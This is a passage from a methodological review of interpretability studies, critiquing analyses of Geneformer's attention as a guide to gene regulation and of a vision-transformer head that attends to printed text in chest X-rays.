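This is hard to reconcile with the fact that, in the same matched data, adding attention to the three statistics still changed the AUROC by 0.000. After good matching the statistics should be nearly useless, so a predictor that scores 0.609 should improve on them. Judging by the sample sizes, the matching was probably incomplete. About 15,700 responding pairs with five matches each would need 78,000 matches, but the data contain only about 43,500. Many genes must have been matched more than once but counted only once, which would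 leave the groups unbalanced and could account for some of the 0.609.

Another possibility is that the regression missed a real signal. It pooled all the experiments, whereas the 0.609 is an average of rankings made within each one, and a weight of 0.01 may be high for one silenced gene and low for another.

### Removing what single-gene statistics predict

Residualisation subtracts the part of each attention score that the single-gene statistics can predict, then tests the remainder. Kendiukhov applied it to a different task, recovering the links in TRRUST, a database of known transcription factors and their targets. In K562, attention's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about 76% of its advantage over chance, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

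In RPE1, attention fell from 0.722 to 0.527, but correlation rose from 0.656 to 0.692. Kendiukhov attributes the rise to suppression. Differences in activity and variance had apparently added noise to the correlations, and subtracting them made the regulatory links easier to detect.

Residualisation can remove too much. A gene may be variable because a transcription factor keeps switching it on and off, in which case subtracting everything that variance predicts would also subtract part of the effect of regulation. The 76% loss shows that attention overlaps heavily with simple statistics, but some of that overlap could be real biology.

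### Removing the heads that looked most regulatory

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their weights matched TRRUST, switched off the highest-ranked heads, and recalculated the AUROC for the 280 K562 experiments.

| Heads removed | AUROC | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | | |
| 20 most regulatory | 0.703 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 50 most regulatory | 0.701 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
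| 10 random | 0.701 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | 0.697 | 0.33 | < 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 random | 0.704 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Removing the 5 or 10 most regulatory heads made no significant difference either. Kendiukhov concludes that these heads are less important than random ones.

The drop for 20 random heads is small in practical terms. Out of 1,000 pairs of a responding and a non-responding gene, the ranking would put about 697 in the right order instead of 704. The d of 0.33 is large by comparison because, in a paired comparison, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The average change was 0.0071, so that standard deviation must have been only about 0.02. The AUROC itself varied far more between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.147, and dividing by that gives a d of 0.05. The p-value is tiny because the small drop occurs fairly consistently over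 280 experiments (a paired t-test would have t = 0.33 × √280, or 5.5).

The drop also depended on which heads were in the set, since removing 50 random heads had almost no effect. Showing that regulatory heads matter less than others would require comparing them with many random sets of the same size.

Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the AUROC by 0.0000, as did disabling the feed-forward part of layer 15 or of layers 13 to 15. (The feed-forward part processes each token separately after attention has mixed them.) These results are suspiciously exact, probably because the changes came too late in the network to affect the measurement. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of layer 13's attention weights, which the network computes before it reaches layer 13's feed-forward part or layer 14. If Kendiukhov also scored the altered models on layer 13's attention weights, the AUROC could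 not have changed. Disabling the feed-forward part of layer 8, which comes earlier, lowered it by 0.005.

This could also explain much of the main result. Attention matches TRRUST best in the later layers, so many of the most regulatory heads probably come too late in the network to affect layer 13. A random set would include more heads from earlier layers.

Kendiukhov found that replacing attention with equal weights in Geneformer's regulatory heads changed the model's own output about 23 times as much as doing so in the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov takes this as proof that the interventions worked and that the heads are truly redundant. But it also suggests that Geneformer's predictions about hidden genes depend more on the regulatory heads than on random ones.

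These tests calculated AUROC from Geneformer's attention weights, not from predictions of experimental outcomes, so the ablations measured how much some attention weights depend on other parts of the network. A more informative test would lower one gene's activity in the model's input, compare the predicted changes in other genes with those measured in the real experiment, and check whether removing the regulatory heads makes the predictions worse.

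### The same comparison in other cells

Layer 15, not layer 13, best predicted the K562 experiments. To avoid favouring attention unfairly, Kendiukhov chose the best layer using four fifths of the experiments and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. Layer 15 was chosen every time, with an AUROC of 0.743. Taken alone, this result would support the claim that attention significantly outperforms correlation (p = 0.017 after correction for the 18 layers). The table shows the results for other datasets.

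| Data | Silenced genes | Attention's AUROC minus correlation's | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, main dataset | 280 | +0.040 | 0.22 |
| K562, Adamson dataset | 77 | about −0.10 (in other layers) | −0.56 |
| RPE1 | 1,167 | +0.090 | 0.47 |
| Neurons grown from stem cells | 7 | +0.058 | 0.80 |
| T cells | 7 | +0.029 | 0.16 |

If the paired differences follow a normal distribution, the share of experiments in which attention does better is Φ(d). For a d of 0.22, that share is 59%, close to the 161 out of 280 (57.5%) that Kendiukhov counted. For the other two large datasets, the formula gives 29% and 68%. The neuron dataset has the largest d, but seven experiments are too few to establish even an effect of that size.

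Kendiukhov describes the Adamson dataset as an experiment that activates genes, and presents the reversal as a difference between activation and silencing. That seems to be a mistake, because Adamson and colleagues describe silencing genes with CRISPRi, in the same K562 cells. It also seems unlikely that Kendiukhov used an activation dataset and cited the wrong paper. *Trimodal, uncertainty-guided whole-slide framework for genome-scale spatial expression and image-only virtual perturbation* counts 87 conditions in the Adamson data and 283 in a separate K562 activation dataset, and the 77 experiments fit the Adamson data much better.

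The reversal is more worrying if both datasets silence genes in K562, because then neither the cell line nor the type of intervention explains it. The choice of genes may be one cause. Adamson and colleagues selected about 100 genes whose loss disturbs the part of the cell that folds proteins, so many of their experiments probably trigger the same stress response.

The result also depends on which genes are ranked. For 418 of the RPE1 experiments, Kendiukhov ranked about 3,300 genes and then only the 2,000 most variable, using the same cells, model and attention scores both times. Correlation scored slightly higher than attention on the longer list (0.723 against 0.699), but attention scored much higher on the shorter one (0.762 against 0.593).

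The comparison between attention and correlation changes sign with the length of the gene list, so it is weak support for any claim about what a model learned. In the essay, Kendiukhov takes this change as a sign that the models learned something other than co-expression, and he may be right.

### What the attention weights do contain

The evidence for real biological structure in Geneformer's attention is better than the paper's title suggests. Kendiukhov compared each layer's attention weights with TRRUST and with STRING, a database of protein interactions. These are the AUROCs for some layers.

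| Layer | Protein interactions (STRING) | Regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Correlation | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Kendiukhov describes a hierarchy in which the signal for protein interactions weakens from the early layers to the late ones, while the signal for regulation strengthens. The overall trends are significant, but in the table most of the protein-interaction signal disappears immediately after the first layer.

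Attention in layer 15 matches known regulation considerably better than correlation does. It also kept 97% of its association with TRRUST after Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the genes in each pair, which contradicts the claim that attention captures only co-expression. In the supplement, Kendiukhov restates the conclusion that attention contains regulatory signals, but that they are redundant with single-gene statistics for predicting the effect of silencing a gene.

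Attention matches TRRUST partly because some genes appear in it more often than others. A few transcription factors have many known targets, so attention can score well just by giving those genes large weights. In one K562 analysis, attention had an AUROC of 0.66 against TRRUST and about 0.63 against shuffled networks in which every gene kept its number of links, a barely significant difference.

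Even a high AUROC can be useless for mapping which genes regulate which. With scGPT on kidney cells, AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells increased from 200 to 3,000. But only 51 of about 3.7 million gene pairs were known links, so at an AUROC of 0.93, the average known link has about 260,000 other pairs ranked above it. When Kendiukhov kept only the 100 highest-scoring targets of each gene, the match with TRRUST worsened between 200 and 1,000 cells in all nine runs.

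Kendiukhov blames the mixture of cell types. Suppose gene A regulates gene B in only one of five cell states, and its attention weight is 0.10 in that state and 0.01 in the other four. Its average weight is 0.028, so an irrelevant gene with a steady weight of 0.03 ranks higher. The proposed remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), groups similar cells, scores each group separately, and in its main version keeps the highest score. Gene A would then score 0.10 and rank first.

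The paper's main text attributes CSSI's headline improvement of up to 1.85 times to brain data, but the supplement reports the same figure for artificial data, where a measure of accuracy rose from 0.486 to 0.900. In a test with blood cells, CSSI found all 22 known links instead of 19, an improvement of 1.16 times that was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.053).

On real Geneformer attention from 497 brain cells, CSSI raised the AUROC of layer 8 from 0.529 to 0.590 but left the best layer at 0.694. Choosing the best layer made a bigger difference than CSSI, since averaging all layers gave only 0.543. The *scPRINT* paper, which presents a competing model, averaged all of Geneformer's heads to extract its gene network for comparison. This may have made Geneformer look worse than it is.

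Kendiukhov also used the value vectors, by comparing the outputs that two genes receive from attention. This comparison predicted the experimental results worse than the raw weights did, with an AUROC of 0.587 at best. It differs from the contribution weights described earlier, because two genes can receive similar outputs without attending to each other.

### Is predicting an experiment a fair test?

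Silencing a gene also affects genes it doesn't directly regulate. If A activates B and B activates C, silencing A changes C as well. A direct target may also fail to respond because another gene compensates. Kendiukhov acknowledges that predicting the results of such an experiment is not the same as identifying direct regulatory links.

About 56 genes responded in an average experiment. As a rough calculation, suppose that only five were direct targets of the silenced gene. A perfect map of direct links would put those five at the top and rank the other 51 no better than chance, so its AUROC would be (5 × 1 + 51 × 0.5)/56, or about 0.54. That is well below attention's 0.704. The score on this test therefore cannot show whether a map of direct links is right or wrong.

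The test of added value is fairer. Moving those five genes from an average position in the single-gene ranking to the top would raise the AUROC from 0.895 to about 0.904, a gain of about 0.009. The observed change was −0.0004, with an upper limit of about zero, which rules out a near-perfect map. But a noisy map would add much less than 0.009, which might be too small for this test to detect.

TRRUST lists direct links, but only a fraction of them, and some may not apply to the cells being studied. In brain data, Kendiukhov compared attention with correlation and three other established methods, two of them designed to infer gene networks. All five did about equally badly, with AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.526, so the benchmark may be at fault. In RPE1 cells, the attention scores of 54 transcription factors separated their known targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.559, which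 is within two standard errors of chance.

The study also lacks a positive control with a known regulatory network. Kendiukhov replies that the procedure can detect effects, because the single-gene statistics reach AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94. Those scores show that it can detect properties of single genes, but not whether it could detect a real link between two genes if attention contained one.

### Looking beyond the attention weights

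Geneformer could be useful even if its attention weights poorly reflect relationships between genes. Its developer, Christina Theodoris, says in an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models* that its predictions were consistently more accurate than those of older machine-learning methods. Simulated changes to its input also pointed to a previously unknown transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and laboratory experiments confirmed that the cells need it to contract with normal force. Independent comparisons have been less favourable. Kendiukhov's essay cites a study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which none of five such models predicted the effects of perturbations better than simple linear methods.

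Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders to look for biological knowledge in the models' internal activity instead of their attention weights. Kendiukhov's follow-up, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), matched 29% to 59% of the features to known biological categories, but a measure of how specifically the features responded to perturbed genes reached only 6.2%. Kendiukhov concludes that the models mostly represent co-expression and pathways. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found that changing some features could remove unwanted technical effects from the models' output while keeping the biological signal. This is evidence that the output depends on those features, but it does not concern regulation.

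Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, accept that raw attention is a poor guide to regulation, but argue that the models contain regulatory knowledge that simple methods fail to extract. They set every gene in an artificial cell to the same level, change one gene in steps, and record how the model's prediction for another gene changes. A second method uses gradients at each level. They then train a small classifier on known links to learn which response patterns indicate regulation, and test it on genes it has not seen.

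Qi and colleagues report much better results from their classifier than from attention or from setting a gene to zero. But the classifier may have learned only which genes tend to be regulators. They partly address this by comparing their method with a classifier that receives the sum of the two genes' embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents each gene. They report that their method beats this baseline, which has information about each gene but none about how one affects the other. However, the sum is the same in either order, so the baseline cannot learn that one gene is a typical regulator and the other a typical target. Giving it the two embeddings separately would be a harder test.

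## Chest X-rays: an attention head that follows printed text

Kendiukhov removed attention heads that seemed to track biology. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a head that tracks the hospital codes and patient details that scanners print in the corners of chest X-rays. This text has no medical meaning, but a classifier could use it as a shortcut, as it might use the rulers in the neck X-rays.

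The study found a head that often gives the top-left corner of the image far more weight than the middle of the chest. Changing the contents of the corner changed the head's attention, but the study did not show that the head affects a diagnosis.

### Searching 144 heads

They used ViT-Base/16, a general image classifier that Google trained on photographs. It has 12 layers of 12 heads and divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. For each head, they took the classification token's weights and recorded the largest weight on any patch and the entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread:

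H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Equal weights on all 196 patches would give an entropy of ln 196, or 5.28. Heads in the first six layers averaged 5.0 to 5.2. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 were below 3.0. One of them, L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8), had an entropy of 2.88, about the same as if it had divided its attention equally among 18 patches. It gave one patch a weight of 0.346, while the largest weight in any other head was 0.124. On an X-ray with "D CLINO" printed in the top-left corner, its largest weight was on the text.

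That X-ray was the first they examined, and its peak weight was also 0.346, so the search may have used only that image. To check whether the pattern was common, they took 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and calculated

ratio = mean weight in the top-left 3 × 3 patches / mean weight in the central 6 × 6 patches

They treated the central patches as the lungs, although the heart and spine fill much of that area. They counted an image as affected if its ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 of the 200 images. The mean ratio was 57.5 for those images and 0.77 for the other 77.

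The nine corner patches of affected images had an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the total, compared with 4.6% under an even split. Most of the head's attention therefore fell outside the corner, even though the mean corner-to-centre ratio was 57.5. The ratios are so high largely because the centre received so little weight. With a corner weight of 0.0164, the ratio is 3.2 if each central patch gets an even share (0.0051) and 55 if each gets 0.0003. A few extreme images also raise the mean, since the highest ratio was 311.

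Muhumuza and Kalenzi then repeated the analysis on a second set of X-rays, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on two other vision transformers.

| Model and head | X-rays | Affected | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16, L8H10 | COVID-19 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Base/16, L8H10 | NIH | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base, L9H2 | COVID-19 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
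| ViT-Large/16, L8H8 | COVID-19 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The NIH result is the most convincing of these replications because it tests the same head on new images. For the other two models, the researchers searched all the heads again using the original X-rays. ViT-Large has 384 heads, so finding at least one that favoured the corner would not be surprising. The paper also doesn't report how often an ordinary head has a ratio above 2, so readers can't judge whether 62% or 88% is unusual.

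### Sorting and testing by the same ratio

Muhumuza and Kalenzi compared the ratios in affected images with those in unaffected images using a Mann-Whitney test and reported p < 0.0001. They present this result and the lack of overlap between the groups as evidence of two distinct populations.

The test was circular because it compared the groups on the same ratio that defined them. Every affected image has a ratio above 2 and every other image has a ratio of 2 or less, so the groups cannot overlap. If each affected image is paired with each unaffected one, the affected image has the higher ratio in all 123 × 77 = 9,471 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 1 and a p-value of about 10⁻³². Two hundred random numbers would give the same p-value if they were split at a cut-off with 123 of them above it. The tests in the three replications have the same flaw.

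There could still be two populations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi say that moving the cut-off anywhere between 2 and 10 would leave the groups the same, which would be good evidence of two populations if few images had ratios in that range. But they support this with the group means and the lack of overlap, both of which depend on how the images were sorted. The highest ratio among the unaffected images was 1.93, so there is no obvious gap just below the cut-off.

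A valid test would sort the images without using attention. Someone who had not seen the attention maps could mark which X-rays have text in the corner, and the researchers could then compare the two groups' ratios. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the 62% to how many images contain text but don't report that number.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi did compare some properties of the images themselves. Pixel brightness varied more within the corners of affected images (p < 0.0001), as one would expect if those corners contained text. But the density of edges did not differ significantly (p = 0.622), which is surprising because letters have many edges. The head may respond to contrast in general, whether from text or from something else, such as the border of the X-ray. They call it a "corner-contrast detector".

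### Painting over the text

The strongest evidence comes from changing the images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first replaced the top-left 56 by 56 pixels with a square of average grey. The weight on the lungs rose 7.8-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0202, but this is weaker evidence of a recovery than it appears, because the weight on the corner also rose even though the text was gone.

The weights must sum to 1, so both regions can gain attention only if the rest of the image loses it. The grey square had disrupted attention across the whole X-ray, so the 7.8-fold increase cannot be attributed to removing the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that a flat grey square on an X-ray is a high-contrast object that attracts the head's attention. They still count this experiment as one of two that verify the head's behaviour.

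The better experiment used inpainting, which fills a region with texture estimated from its surroundings. After inpainting, the weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. The weight on the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in affected images and hardly changed in the others (0.99-fold), a significant difference (p < 0.0001).

Unlike the ratio test, this comparison could have failed, because the researchers formed the groups before they measured the change. The result shows that the contents of the corner influence where the head attends. A fixed preference for the top-left position could not explain it, since inpainting leaves the position unchanged.

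The inpainting result is weaker evidence that the head responds to text in particular. Inpainting removes everything in the region, including any borders or parts of the shoulder. The weight on the corner fell in 158 images, at most 123 of which were affected, so it also fell in at least 35 of the 77 unaffected images.

Part of the increase for the lungs is automatic. If the corner loses its 15% of the weight and the other patches keep their relative proportions, each of their weights rises by a factor of 1/0.85, or 1.18. In an image where the corner had half the weight, the weight of every other patch would double. An average factor of 1.52 therefore doesn't show that the head shifted weight to the lungs in particular, because the shoulders and background may have gained just as much.

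Because of how the groups were formed, affected images tend to have unusually little weight on the centre, so almost any disturbance is more likely to raise that weight than lower it. Inpainting an equally large region elsewhere would show how much of the 1.52 comes from this effect. A better test would be to insert "D CLINO" in different corners of X-rays that have no text and check whether the head's attention follows it.

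### Removing the head

To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed it from two classifiers that other developers had trained on chest X-rays. One was trained on a large collection called CheXpert and chooses among four conditions and "no finding". The other detects pneumonia. In the CheXpert classifier, they also removed L8H10 together with L7H2 and L9H3, the other two heads with low entropy. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages they report.

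| Classifier | Heads removed | Changed predictions, affected images | Changed predictions, other images | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | L8H10 | 6 of 123 (4.9%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.340 |
| CheXpert | All three | 12 of 123 (9.8%) | 9 of 77 (11.7%) | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 1 of 123 (0.8%) | 0 of 77 | 0.435 |

Removing L8H10 did not change more predictions in the affected images, although it should have if the classifiers used that head to read text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text shortcut is stored redundantly, so other heads take over when some are removed. They warn that testing a model's outputs cannot detect such a shortcut.

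Redundancy is possible, but the simpler explanation is that the head doesn't matter for these diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that removing three heads rules this out, but both explanations predict the same result. If the text has no influence on the diagnosis, removing three heads that follow it should make no special difference to affected images either. The paper also gives no evidence that L7H2 and L9H3 attend to text. They were chosen for low entropy, and their largest weights were only about 0.09.

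Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured only how inpainting changed attention. Comparing the classifiers' diagnoses on the inpainted X-rays could have settled the question, because painting over the text removes it for every head at once, so no head can compensate for another. If painting over the text changed the diagnoses more often than painting over an equally large blank region, the text would matter, and the null result for individual heads would be good evidence of redundancy. If the diagnoses stayed the same, there would be little reason to suspect a shortcut in these images.

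The ablations also used too few images to rule out a moderate effect. In the CheXpert classifier, the difference between affected and other images in the rate of changed predictions after removing L8H10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +6 percentage points. If the true rates were 10% in affected images and 5% in the others, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, the rate in affected images would have to be about 18%.

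The p-value of 0.340 probably comes from changes in the classifier's confidence, since the counts alone would give about 0.92. Confidence is a more sensitive measure, but the true AUROC would still have to be about 0.62 (a d of about 0.4) for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The pneumonia result is almost uninformative, since its p-value of 0.435 is exactly what a Mann-Whitney test gives when one prediction changes in one group and none in the other.

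### A head from a different model

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8) in the general image model but removed it from the X-ray classifiers. They sorted the images by the general model's attention and don't report whether L8H10 attends to the corner in either classifier. In *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification*, the developer lxyuan lists a different version of Google's model as the starting point for the pneumonia classifier.

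The head may well behave similarly in both. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi further trained every layer of the general model on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. But further training can change how later layers use a head without changing where it attends, so the match would need checking in each classifier.

They also suggest, on very weak evidence, that this training may entrench the shortcut. They cite a rise in the share of affected images from 61.5% to 62.5%, but that is a net increase of two images, and the mean ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2 (p = 0.009).

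More fundamentally, the general model had never learned to diagnose anything from X-rays, so its attention to the corner cannot be a shortcut learned from one hospital's habits. It more likely learned to respond to text or contrast from photographs. A classifier could learn to use this attention as a shortcut, but only if the text were related to the diagnosis in the training data, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't test for that relation. They do cite a study by DeGrave and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers had learned such shortcuts, using hospital-specific features of the images instead of signs of disease.

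### Storage patches and registers

Vision transformers sometimes give large weights to patches for reasons unrelated to what those patches show. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, about 2% of patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches attracted large attention weights, even though they were usually in plain background areas and looked much like their neighbours.

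To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of single patches. Classifiers given long vectors were worse at locating the patch in the image (22.8% correct, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches) but much better at identifying the subject of the whole image. For example, they identified the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for ordinary patches. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model reuses patches with little useful information to store information about the whole image.

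To fix this, they added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store this information. Models trained with registers no longer had the long patch vectors, and their attention maps were much cleaner. But Su and colleagues note that registers move attention sinks instead of eliminating them, so the weight that used to fall on the background now goes to the registers.

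L8H10 might be attending to storage patches in the corner, which ViT-Base/16 could plausibly have. In DINOv2, only the larger models had long vectors, but Darcet and colleagues also found them in models the size of ViT-Base that had learned from labels or captions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found them in even smaller models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* Other models lack them, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found no comparable spikes in MAE, a large image model.

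The order of the layers fits as well. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in another model of this size to fewer than ten neurons in layer 6. After that layer, the classification token began to give large weights to the patches with long vectors. L8H10 and the other two focused heads are in layers 7 to 9.

Storage could also explain why removing the head had so little effect. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that some heads in DINOv2 concentrate on a sink in nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never do. Some sinks have a value vector close to zero, as many sinks in text do, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing to the output. Setting such a value vector to zero barely changed the model's final patch vectors. Other sinks look the same on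 an attention map but pass on a shared signal, and removing that signal changed the patch vectors substantially.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, studied a ViT-Base/16 trained on labelled photographs. They ranked patches by how closely their vectors matched the classification token's, not by attention weight. The best matches were mostly background. Covering more than half of the image, best matches first, did not reduce accuracy, but covering the worst matches first reduced it sharply. A patch can therefore closely resemble the model's summary of an image without containing the evidence for it.

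Storage does not fully explain L8H10's behavior. Storage patches usually form in plain areas, but the corners of affected X-rays had more contrast than the others, and painting over them reduced their weight in most images. If the head attended only to plain patches, smoothing a corner should not have reduced its weight. Storage and attention to text might both be involved, since the ratio averages nine patches and cannot distinguish the one with the text from an empty one beside it.

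The grey square fits the storage explanation better than it fits Muhumuza and Kalenzi's. If its 56 pixels were measured on the resized image, the square was three and a half patches wide and high. In that case, the nine patches used for the ratio were entirely grey, and the square's edges fell in the patches just outside them. The nine patches had no contrast of their own but closely resembled their neighbours, as storage patches typically do. This is only weak evidence, because information about the edges could still have reached the nine patches through earlier layers.

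Measuring the length of the corner patches' vectors would be an easy first check but might not be conclusive, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found attention artifacts on patches whose vectors were of ordinary length. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues offer a more direct test. They edited the few neurons responsible for the long vectors to move those vectors to patches of their choice, and the classification token's attention moved with them. They could also move the vectors to an added token outside the image without retraining the model. If L8H10 stopped attending to the corner after this change, storage would be the likely cause, but if it still attended to the printed text, storage would be much less likely.
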